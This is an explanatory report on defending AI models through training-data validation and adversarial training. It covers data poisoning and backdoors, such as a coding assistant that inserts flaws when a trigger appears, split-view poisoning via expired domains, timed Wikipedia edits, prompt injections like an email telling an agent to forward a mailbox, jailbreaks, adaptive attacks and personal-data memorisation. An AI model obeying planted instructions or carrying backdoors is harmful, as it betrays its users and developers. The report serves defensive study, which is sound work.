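# Training-data validation and adversarial training as defences for AI models: backdoors, personal information, bias and manipulated inputs

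## How models learn from data and how inputs can mislead them

Training-data validation means checking the sources and contents of training data, and removing or changing what fails the check, before a model learns from it. Adversarial training means deliberately attacking a model during its training and teaching it the correct response to each attack, so that it copes better with similar attacks later. Both defences belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. The earliest attacks on training data listed in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, date from 2006 and 2008. They targeted software for detecting computer worms and spam.

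### What training does, and on what

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text, split into short chunks called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. During training, software feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of predictions, the model has learned grammar, many facts, and whatever other regularities the text contained. An image classifier learns in much the same way, but it predicts a label such as "stop sign" instead of the next token. This procedure does not distinguish honest examples from planted ones, so a model learns from both.

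Commercial developers publish little about their data, so the stages of training are easiest to see in Olmo 3, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI released in full. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly text from web crawls, along with many academic PDFs. The models then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to prepare them for long documents.

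A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused most of the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. About 302,000 of the examples come from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with a chatbot, so strangers contributed to the data even at this late and carefully assembled stage.

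Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining data. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need roughly 250 years to read the post-training data and more than 30,000 years to read the pretraining data. A large workforce could at least check a sensible sample of the post-training data, but checks on the pretraining data have to be mostly automatic.

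Outsiders know only the broad categories of data used to train closed models. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reviewed the disclosures that OpenAI and Anthropic made under a new California law and found no specific datasets in either, only headings such as publicly available information, data from partners, data from users or human evaluators, and synthetic data (text generated by other models). Anthropic's notice on model training gives a similar list: pages its crawler collects, datasets it buys or finds openly available, conversations users agree to share, and internal material. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September 2026, mentions deduplication and automatic classification among the company's filtering methods. It also mentions workers, recruited through outside platforms, who choose between answers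 and try out attacks.

### Three faults in the data, one in use

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. The result can be crude, as with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which kept learning from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016, Microsoft took Tay down less than a day after launch because users had corrupted it. A backdoor is a subtler result, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, topic or style. For example, a coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound code except in projects that mention a certain company, where it inserts a security flaw. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the model behaves normally without the trigger and the poisoned examples may be a tiny share of the data.

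Personal information can enter training data without any attacker. For example, a sports club might put a member's telephone number on its website, where a crawler copies the page, and a model trained on it might later reproduce the number for a stranger. Researchers use the term "memorisation" for a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data. Anthropic acknowledges that names, contact information and biographical details appear incidentally in the data it collects.

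Bias is a systematic skew in the data that the model learns. If text on the web links forgetfulness with old age more often than is accurate, the model may do the same. One test that Anthropic runs describes two organisers of a book club, one aged 78 and one aged 22, and asks which of them was forgetful. The right answer is "unknown" because the description contains too little information to tell, and a model that picks the older person has relied on a stereotype.

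A model trained on sound data can still go wrong when somebody manipulates its input. An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a model handles it wrongly. A common example is a stop sign with small changes that a car's vision system reads as a speed limit. A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else. For instance, an assistant sorting a person's e-mail might open a message telling it to forward the mailbox to an outside address. Vassilev and colleagues also apply the term to some attacks by users, but the narrower definition used here distinguishes the attacker from the victim. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, as one stream of text.

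### What an attacker has to control

To get malicious text into pretraining data, an attacker may only need to publish it on a web page that a crawler will collect. An attacker may also be able to change the contents of an existing dataset, since publishers of large datasets often distribute a list of web addresses and leave the downloading to the developer. Some of those domains lapse, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy them and change what the addresses serve. The basic remedy is for the publisher to supply a cryptographic hash of each item, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does, and for the developer to check each download against it. This detects changes made after publication, but not pages that were already malicious when the publisher listed them.

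Post-training data is harder for an outsider to reach, but many people handle it. Contract labellers write example answers or pick the better of two, and can do either dishonestly. Users whose conversations are used for training can also manipulate the data to some extent. Both groups can introduce bias unintentionally if their members share the same assumptions, as can developers who rely too heavily on one kind of source.

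Attacks on a finished model require less access than attacks on its training. A jailbreak needs only an account and a prompt. A prompt injection requires control of a document that will be read by an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an e-mail account. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker may change a pop-up and the look of pages under their control, but not the user's task, the agent's parameters or prompt, or the defence. These limits fairly describe what the owner of a hostile website can do. The text on such a website may divert an agent from its task, and may also poison a later model if a crawler collects it for training.

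According to Vassilev and colleagues, among attacks on predictive systems such as image classifiers, backdoors are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. With an image classifier, somebody has to put the trigger into the picture. With a language model, the attacker can sometimes rely on ordinary users to supply the trigger. If it is a product name, customers will eventually type it.

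### Measuring a defence

The main measure reported is usually the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants, or the share of test cases in which an attack succeeds within a stated number of attempts. The second is the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that a filter or detector wrongly flags. For a model trained to refuse, the equivalent is the share of harmless requests it refuses. The third is performance on ordinary tasks. The invented numbers below show what happens when one of these measures is missing. Each setup is tested on 100 attacks, 100 harmless requests on sensitive subjects (such as a nurse asking about overdoses) and 100 everyday tasks.

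| Setup | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Everyday tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60 | 0 | 90 |
| Keyword blocker | 3 | 40 | 90 |
| Heavy retraining | 3 | 2 | 65 |
| Light retraining | 45 | 2 | 89 |
| Filter plus moderate retraining | 8 | 4 | 88 |

Without the middle column, the keyword blocker looks perfect, because everyday tasks rarely contain its keywords and the test no longer includes the nurse. Heavy retraining looks just as good without the last column, and light retraining passes if attacks aren't counted. The defence in the bottom row does not have the single best result in any column, but most developers would choose it.

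Real trade-offs between refusing malicious requests and helping with permitted ones are narrower. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious and 61 permitted coding requests, ten times each. Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones, while Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6% and helped with 99.7%, so neither was better on both measures. Vassilev and colleagues recommend judging a defence on all such qualities together, and counting it as a clear improvement only if it improves one without worsening another.

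False positives matter most in data screening, where bad items are rare. Suppose a corpus of one million documents contains 100 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 95 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents. The filter discards about 10,000 harmless documents to remove 95 poisoned ones, and still misses five.

Attack success rates need care as well. If each attempt on a given request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

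$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an example in which a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time ($p = 0.01$), but 90 attempts against the same model produce at least one success about 60% of the time. The measured success rate also depends on who or what judges whether an answer is harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons between rates that do not measure the same thing.

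### Fixed lists and adaptive attacks

Many evaluators run a published list of attacks against the defended model and report how few succeed. But the list contains prompts that worked on earlier models, and a model can learn to block those prompts, or similar ones, without any improvement in the underlying problem. Real attackers will also change a blocked prompt and try again. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Typically, a person or program proposes an attack, observes the outcome, revises the attack and repeats the process.

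Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap on a small open model, where the defences that did best on fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. That study also measures how often the agent completes the user's task while under attack, which shows whether a defence blocks the injection by abandoning the task.

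Adaptive attacks vary widely in effort, though. In the web-agent benchmark, the attacker gets ten rounds of queries. Nasr and colleagues allowed a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. A high success rate in such a test shows that the defence can be broken, but gives little indication of how often a casual attacker would break it. A low success rate for a weak adaptive attack proves even less. The same caution applies to data screening, because a poisoner who knows how a filter works can write documents that pass it.

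### What each defence can reach

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, sort defences against poisoning by whether they act before, during or after training. Training-data validation acts before training. In principle it can stop all three faults in the data, since a model cannot memorise a telephone number or learn a trigger that is absent from its training data. In practice it removes only what the checker can recognise. It also cannot stop a backdoor that arrives inside a ready-made model from another supplier or through tampered training code, or a manipulated web page that an agent opens after training. Even flawless data would not make a classifier immune to altered stop signs, because models trained on clean images misread them too.

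Adversarial training changes how a model responds to inputs, so it can help against jailbreaks, prompt injections and altered images, at least those that resemble the attacks its developers thought to generate. It does little against a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, because developers cannot train on a condition they have not found. It can teach a model to decline to recite a telephone number, but the model has still learned the number. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that, as long as a model retains any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will bring it out. An attacker still has to find that prompt, and adversarial training can make the search take more effort than the attacker is willing to put in.

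## How a training corpus is assembled and screened

Developers built most of their data screening to remove junk, such as spam, navigation menus and duplicate press releases. Any protection against planted text has to come largely from the same screening. Olmo 3 is a good example of how this screening works, because Ettinger and colleagues published counts for almost every step.

### Choosing sources and extracting text

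Web pages supply 76% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, academic PDFs 14% and program code 7%. Mathematical web pages, Wikipedia and papers from the repository arXiv make up the rest. The web pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive that has saved snapshots of the web since 2007. The Allen Institute used 104 snapshots, from mid-2013 to late 2024, which together hold 252.6 billion documents. Many of these are repeat captures of the same page.

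A saved web page is mostly code, with menus, cookie notices and advertisements around the text that a reader would want. An extraction program keeps that text and drops the rest, and how well it does so affects the model. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they built FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens. They trained small models that differed only in their data, and those trained on text from a careful extractor did clearly better than those trained on the plain-text files that Common Crawl provides.

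### Rules that discard most of the web

The Olmo 3 pipeline then applies a series of simple rules, and these discard about 85% of the documents.

| Step | What it discards | Documents removed (billions) | Share of starting pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address filter | Pages whose address is on a blocklist or contains a banned word | 2.3 | 0.9% |
| Length | Very short and very long pages | 103.4 | 40.4% |
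| Symbols | Pages with too few letters and digits | 56.5 | 22.1% |
| Repetition | Pages that repeat themselves heavily | 32.1 | 12.5% |
| Line clean-up | Pages with almost nothing left after the removal of stock phrases | 7.1 | 2.8% |
| Language | Pages that a classifier does not score as English | 6.2 | 2.4% |
| Sentence rules | Pages with under five sentences, or at least 20% suspect ones | 9.3 | 3.7% |

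The removals add up to about three billion more documents than the difference between the published totals, so the figures are approximate. They also depend on the order of the steps. The language filter looks unimportant mainly because it ran late, after most pages had already been removed. After all the rules were applied, 38.7 billion documents remained.

The address filter is the only one of these steps that uses a page's origin, and it removes less than 1%. The stricter blocklist in *CuraWeb* (2026), another corpus drawn from Common Crawl, removed 5.5% of the documents that reached it. But a blocklist contains only sites already identified as bad, so it will usually not include a respectable domain that recently lapsed and now belongs to someone else.

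The whole rule-based stage cost about $11,300 in rented computing, processing about 22 million documents per dollar. At that price, a program can count characters and look for stock phrases, but it cannot check whether a page's claims are true.

Filtering removed a smaller share of the PDFs. The institute's own crawler started from academic sites and paper repositories and collected 238 million files. Checks on language, spam and text conversion left 160 million. Deduplication reduced that to 156 million, a filter for personal information to 148 million, and rules against pages full of tables and numbers to 108 million. The remaining files were 45% of the original collection, which suggests that choosing good sources can save a lot of filtering.

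### Removing duplicates

For exact deduplication, the pipeline computes a short fingerprint of each document's text and keeps one document per fingerprint. This cut the web pool from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion documents.

Near-copies are harder, because changing one word changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody can compare 12.8 billion documents pair by pair. The usual method, MinHash, starts by treating each document as a set of short token sequences, in this case five tokens long. The similarity $J$ of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. MinHash gives each document a list of small fingerprints, designed so that any one of them matches between two documents with probability $J$. The Olmo 3 pipeline uses 26 groups of 11 fingerprints and compares two documents further if at least one whole group matches. The chance of that is

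$$1-(1-J^{11})^{26}.$$

The first check had about a 90% chance of flagging two documents that were 80% similar, and about a 1% chance if they were 50% similar. A second check then measured the similarity more directly and discarded false matches. The pipeline kept the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near-copies, which left 9.8 billion documents. A last pass removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes inside documents. This cut the remaining text by 14% and left 9.7 billion documents.

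Deduplicating more does not always improve a corpus. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated FineWeb across all 96 of its snapshots at once, the oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their data, and models trained on the result barely improved. In one 2013 snapshot, the 10% that survived was worse than the text removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. They instead deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens rather than 4 trillion. Ettinger and colleagues deduplicated everything together but then repeated the best documents, which may be why this worked for them.

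Deduplication reduces memorisation and limits how often a single planted page can appear in the corpus. But if it keeps the newest near-copy of a page, and somebody has tampered with that page since an earlier crawl, the corpus keeps the tampered version.

### Scoring quality

A quality classifier is a small model that gives each document a score. For Olmo 3, the institute trained one with fastText, a tool that classifies text by its words and short phrases and takes little enough computation to run on billions of pages. The examples of good text came from collections of questions and answers and of chatbot conversations, including WildChat, so "quality" here means something like resemblance to a helpful answer. The examples of bad text were a 30-gigabyte sample of ordinary web pages.

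The pipeline sorts documents into 24 topics and ranks them by score within each topic. It drops the bottom 40% and repeats the top 5% up to seven times. Ettinger and colleagues compared this with keeping only documents above a cut-off score. They trained billion-parameter models on each dataset and measured how well they predicted correct answers. On code, the model trained on the repeated data had an error of 0.72 bits per byte, against 0.88 for the best cut-off. Its error was also lower on mathematics and general questions. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, a little over 1% of the initial captures.

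Other developers get their scores from larger models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus that started as 245 billion raw pages. A judge model graded a few thousand documents per subject area from 0 to 4, and the developers then trained small classifiers to imitate the grades. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes a model whose developers trained no quality classifier of their own. They combined several published corpora and kept the filters that came with them. That saves work, but the new model is trained on whatever the earlier filters missed.

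These experiments show that quality scoring makes models more capable, but they don't test whether it makes them safer. It could make them less safe, because a planted page written in the style of a clear, helpful answer should score well, and the pipeline might then repeat it in the training data.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) measures how much deliberately planted text gets through corpus filters. The FineWeb filters kept 27 (17%) of 158 audited documents from Poison Fountain, a project that offers faulty text for AI crawlers to collect, compared with 33% of ordinary English pages. But 23 of those 27 documents (85%) contained defects, compared with 70% before filtering. With so few documents that rise may be chance, but there is no sign that the filters were better at keeping sound documents than faulty ones. Filters did better against Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in endless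 generated pages. Between 2% and 7% of its pages got through, depending on the pipeline. These results are roughly what one would expect from filters based on the form of text, which remove gibberish but let through a fair amount of fluent error.

### Safety filters and test questions

Safety filtering of web text usually means removing pornography, abuse and similar material. C4, an older corpus, dropped any page that contained even one word from a list. To avoid losing pages over a stray swear word, the developers of a German model described in *From Data to Device* (2026) instead limited the proportion of such words. In the Olmo 3 web pipeline, the step aimed most directly at such material is the address filter. The topic classifier also has a category for adult content. In a test against labels from a larger model, about 89% of the pages it put in that category belonged there, but it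 found only 57% of the pages that did, so a developer who relied on it to remove adult content would miss many of them.

Developers also try to remove evaluation questions from the training data, since a model that has trained on the answers may score higher than its abilities warrant. Ettinger and colleagues did this only after the main pretraining stage, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Their tool samples short token sequences from each training document and looks them up in an index of test questions. When it finds a match, it extends the match in both directions and calculates how much of the question the document contains, giving rare sequences more weight. It removes the document if the result is above a threshold.

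The tool found entire test sets inside widely used public datasets. Removing them lowered the model's scores on some tests, left others unchanged, and raised its score on one set of school mathematics problems. The first version of the tool also missed a whole reading test because of a preprocessing mistake. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to filter out poisoned data, because the developers had the exact text they were looking for and still missed it.

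### Recorded origin, hashes and signatures

These filters select documents by their content. Provenance checks cover where a document came from and whether anyone has changed it since. They matter because a dataset can change after its publisher has inspected it.

One attack that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) takes over expired domains in image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses. They called it split-view poisoning because the developer gets a different version of the data from the one the publisher saw. About $1,000 would often buy enough of a dataset for effective poisoning, according to *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. For COYO-700M, a set of captioned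 images, it could cost as little as $60.

The researchers' other demonstration concerned sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia publishes snapshots twice a month at known times. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy even if an editor reverses it minutes later. The NSA guidance cites an estimate that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It suggests saving the pages in random order or holding new edits for review before releasing a snapshot, but neither measure helps if the reviewers can't recognise the malicious edit.

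Cryptographic hashes protect against split-view poisoning. A standard hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same number. A match therefore shows that the developer has the same file the publisher saw, but not that the file was harmless. A mismatch can result from an attack, but also from a recompressed image or a new advertisement on the page, so a developer who discards every mismatch will lose harmless data as well.

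Text corpora from Common Crawl are less exposed to this attack, because the archive stores the pages themselves and every developer can download the same capture. But nobody reviewed those pages before the archive saved them. According to the NSA guidance, a crawled page has no trusted original to hash, and a legitimate page may change completely between two visits.

If an attacker can replace both a file and its published hash, the altered file will also pass the check. To prevent this, the publisher can sign the hash with a secret key, creating a digital signature that anyone can verify with the matching public key. For a large corpus, *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of poisoned sound classifiers, proposes combining signatures with a Merkle tree. The publisher hashes every record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash represents the entire dataset. Changing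 any record changes that final hash. To check one document out of 9.7 billion, a developer would need about 34 hashes along the path to the top of the tree. The signature shows who vouched for the data, but the publisher may still have signed a poisoned page.

Extraction and clean-up change every document, so the hash of the original page no longer matches the text that the model learns from. In its guidance, the NSA therefore asks organisations to store each altered version as a new entry, with a note of the change, in a signed log that allows additions but no unrecorded edits. If a poisoned document turns up later, the developer can use the log to find its source and anything else that came from there.

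### What closed developers disclose

Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers often treat their curation methods as "closely guarded trade secrets". Companies have published more since then, mostly in broad terms, as in the California disclosures. Anthropic's system card mentions deduplication and classification, which the Olmo 3 pipeline also uses, but an outsider can't tell from the names alone how much each filter removed, what kinds of text the classifiers scored highly, how often they were wrong, or whether anyone checked hashes.

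The European Union requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary goes further in some respects than the headings in the California disclosures, asking for the names of large public datasets and the domains that supplied the most scraped text. It also asks about measures against illegal content, but doesn't require removal counts or error rates for each filter. The summary could therefore be useful to rights holders, but much less so for judging whether the screening would have caught a planted page.

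### What official guidance asks for

The NIST taxonomy from Vassilev and colleagues is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary, not to set rules, and agencies already use it that way. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, issued in March 2026 by New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) with agencies from seven other countries, matches data poisoning to five entries in the taxonomy but biased or low-quality data to none, because no attacker is involved. The guidance tells organisations to keep outside data on isolated systems until automated scans have checked it, and to prefer suppliers they have reason to trust. It also suggests training several models on different subsets of the data and investigating any that behaves differently. This is hardly practical for a model that costs millions of dollars to train,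 and the guidance says it may be too expensive for lower-risk uses.

The NSA guidance is more demanding. It recommends that publishers attach hashes and periodically re-check their sources, and that developers discard whatever fails the check. It also says buyers of datasets and models should consider asking suppliers to certify formally that they know of no compromised data in them. For crawled data, it recommends relying on agreement between sources, such as trusting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many websites. This fits badly with the pipeline described above. Developers would have to count the sites before deduplication, which discards the number of copies, and requiring many copies would exclude most legitimate pages, which appear in only one place.

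The same document advises organisations that can't properly vet crawled data not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust. It recommends no specific filters to developers of large general-purpose models because it treats filtering at that scale as an unsolved research problem and "a best-effort endeavor". It says those developers should ideally attest to their filtering methods and publish test results showing that the methods work.

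## Finding and removing personal information

A web page can pass every filter described so far and still contain somebody's home address. Quality classifiers select for clear, helpful prose, and deduplication removes a page only if another copy exists. Once a model has learned the address, deleting the page no longer protects the person who lives there. Privacy law may also apply to the address. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that the EU's data protection regulation covers personal data even when it is public, while California's privacy law exempts much of what people have made public themselves.

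### Memorisation and extraction

Extraction means prompting a model so that it reproduces something it has memorised. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) recounts early work in which researchers extracted individuals' names and addresses from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that early studies extracted hundreds of training passages verbatim, and that later work bypassed the safeguards of deployed commercial systems on a large scale.

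Measuring extraction takes care because models also invent plausible details. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers sent 5,000 prompts to GPT-J-6B, an older open model, and checked the e-mail addresses in its replies against its training data. On average, 374 different addresses appeared in that data.

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) manually confirmed 483 e-mail addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) in the Pile, an open corpus. They then gave models from the Pythia family, which trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly. The smallest model tested reproduced 2.3% of the e-mail addresses, and the largest reproduced 19.6%. Models of every size reproduced fewer than 5% of the telephone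 numbers.

Some of these completions may be good guesses, since many e-mail addresses consist of a person's name and an employer's domain. To account for correct guesses, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 similar passages written after its training ended. The model correctly continued 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones for ten tokens. Over 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long match is much better evidence of memorisation than a short one.

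A model can memorise more than anyone could realistically extract. By one test, Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would very probably come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Extracting some of the rest would take longer than the age of the universe.

Commercial models have also reproduced long passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports thousands of words of one Harry Potter novel, nearly verbatim, from each of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. The longest passage ranged from 821 words for GPT-4.1 to 9,070 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A famous novel is an extreme case, because the web usually contains far more copies and quotations of it than of a private person's telephone number. All four models have since had successors, but newer models still leak personal details. *Mitigating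 Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (October 2026) found that birthdays, e-mail addresses and home addresses were especially likely to leak.

### Patterns for numbers and addresses

Recall and precision measure how well a detector works. Recall is the share of personal items that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are personal items.

The detectors that need the least computation are regular expressions, which are patterns of characters. A pattern for e-mail addresses matches permitted characters, an @ sign and a domain name. Subramani and colleagues added rules to reject common false matches, such as ISBNs, part numbers, placeholders and area codes that do not exist. They ran the patterns and rules over the entire Pile and checked 1,750 sampled detections by hand, including some from an older set of patterns. The table shows their estimates, with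 precision calculated from the first two columns.

| Type | Detections | Estimated real items | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1.28 million | 278,000 | 22% |
| The same with the +1 country code | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% |

Telephone numbers are hard to identify because so many other things have ten digits. For example, the largest whole number that many programs can store, 2147483647, begins with a Dallas area code, so a pattern can mistake it for a telephone number. Deleting every match would damage a good deal of program code and technical documentation. The check also did not measure recall, since nobody read whole documents to see what the patterns had missed.

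*Hardening x402* (2026), a study of filters for the data attached to AI agents' payments, found that pattern matching was nearly perfect at detecting e-mail addresses, card numbers and US social security numbers, but detected none of the people's names.

### Name recognisers and language-model taggers

The next step up is a named-entity recogniser, a small model that learns from labelled sentences to spot names by the words around them. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines a recogniser with patterns. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared the approaches on 100 synthetic résumés. Patterns, with the applicant's name supplied in advance, found 88.9% of the personal items but missed every referee's name. Adding a recogniser raised that to 100%. But the résumés all had the same layout and used only five different referees' names, so the perfect score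 is weak evidence of how well the method would work on the open web. In *Hardening x402*, the recogniser found only 55.1% of names, largely because many were inside web addresses, with no surrounding sentence for it to use.

Language-model taggers use more of the context. OpenAI (2026) released one called Privacy Filter, which is small enough to run on a laptop. OpenAI built it by replacing the last layer of a model that predicts the next token with one that labels tokens. The tagger reads the text on both sides of each token and labels the token as harmless or as the beginning, middle, end or whole of one of eight kinds of item, such as a private person's name or an account number. A final step chooses the most probable valid sequence of labels, so that a name cannot end before it begins. Other software can then replace each item with a placeholder.

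On its main benchmark, Privacy Filter had 94.0% precision and 98.0% recall. On an unfamiliar set of medical and legal questions, these fell to 41% and 80%. Part of the drop occurred because the second dataset counts only details about the person asking the question as personal information. Further training on a tenth of that dataset's training examples raised both measures to 96%. In an outside test on 100 synthetic samples, *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) measured precision and recall of about 62% each.

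The tagger relies heavily on clues in the surrounding text. When a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before a telephone number, recall was 92%. Recall fell to 57% when the phrase came afterwards and to 32% when there was no clue, which is a problem for pages that list numbers without labels. The filter can also remove too much. In an example e-mail from OpenAI's announcement, it masks a product's launch date, which identifies nobody, along with the sender's name and telephone number.

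*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. The middle column below gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The last column gives recall on the most sensitive items, such as health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

| Detector | F1 | Recall, most sensitive items |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.07 |
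| GLiNER, a multilingual recogniser | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.77 |

Even the best of the five missed nearly a quarter of the most sensitive items. Combining methods can help. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025), a hybrid system found 60.5% of items, while a prompted language model found 43.7% and trained recognisers found 36.2%.

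Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because the benchmarks differ in what they count as personal information. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) found a sentence asking somebody to bring their "YV9022888", which one benchmark labels as a passport number although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. They wrote detailed definitions for 12 types of identifier and had a language model relabel two benchmarks using them. In five categories of one benchmark, between 59% and 86% of the positive examples were labelled only in the original version. A detector could therefore be penalised for ignoring strings that a careful reader would not consider personal.

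Processing time also limits the choice. On one processor core, the fastest recogniser that Yashwant and colleagues tested handled about 74 résumés a second. At that rate, one core would take about four years to process the 9.7 billion web documents left after deduplication for Olmo 3, and most web pages are longer than these résumés. Subramani and colleagues call such tools infeasibly slow for pretraining corpora. That seems too strong for the fastest recognisers if a company has thousands of cores, but it fairly describes running a frontier model over trillions of tokens. As a compromise, Hsu and Berlin had a large model label 1.12 million examples and trained a small detector on the results. At a setting that rarely flagged ordinary conversations, the small detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons with larger detectors.

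### What remains after filtering

A detector with a small error rate can still miss a lot of personal information in a large corpus. If a corpus contains 100 million e-mail addresses and a detector finds 99% of them, one million remain. If a model reproduced those at the 19.6% rate of the largest Pythia model, someone who had the text preceding each address could recover nearly 200,000 of them. With 94% precision, the same detector would also remove about 6.3 million harmless strings. A second, equally sensitive detector would reduce the million missed addresses to 10,000 if its misses were independent of the first one's, but both are likely to miss the same unusual formats.

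*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* audited DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of it and searched this sample with keywords and Presidio, then checked the results by eye because many of Presidio's detections were wrong. The sample contained credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports and social security numbers. One social security number was in a military document that its owner had apparently posted on social media. CommonPool's copy came from another site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it.

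The researchers also searched for résumés. Of 3,634 images that matched their keywords and could still be downloaded, 805 showed legible résumés or cover letters that did not look fake. They matched 168 of these to real people by finding at least three of the same details in an online profile or news article. Scaling this up to the full dataset gives between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. The true number is probably higher, since the keywords would not find every résumé and some applicants have no public profile. Some documents also included other people's details, such as referees' contact information and children's dates of birth.

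CommonPool's publishers tried to protect privacy mainly by running a face detector, so that the download script could blur the faces it found. The detector found 90.5% of faces in their own test, and Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed real faces in at least 100 million images. A commercial detector found 93.8% in the same test, which would have cut the misses by about a third but still left undetected faces in tens of millions of images. Blurring faces also doesn't hide other personal information, such as the text on a passport.

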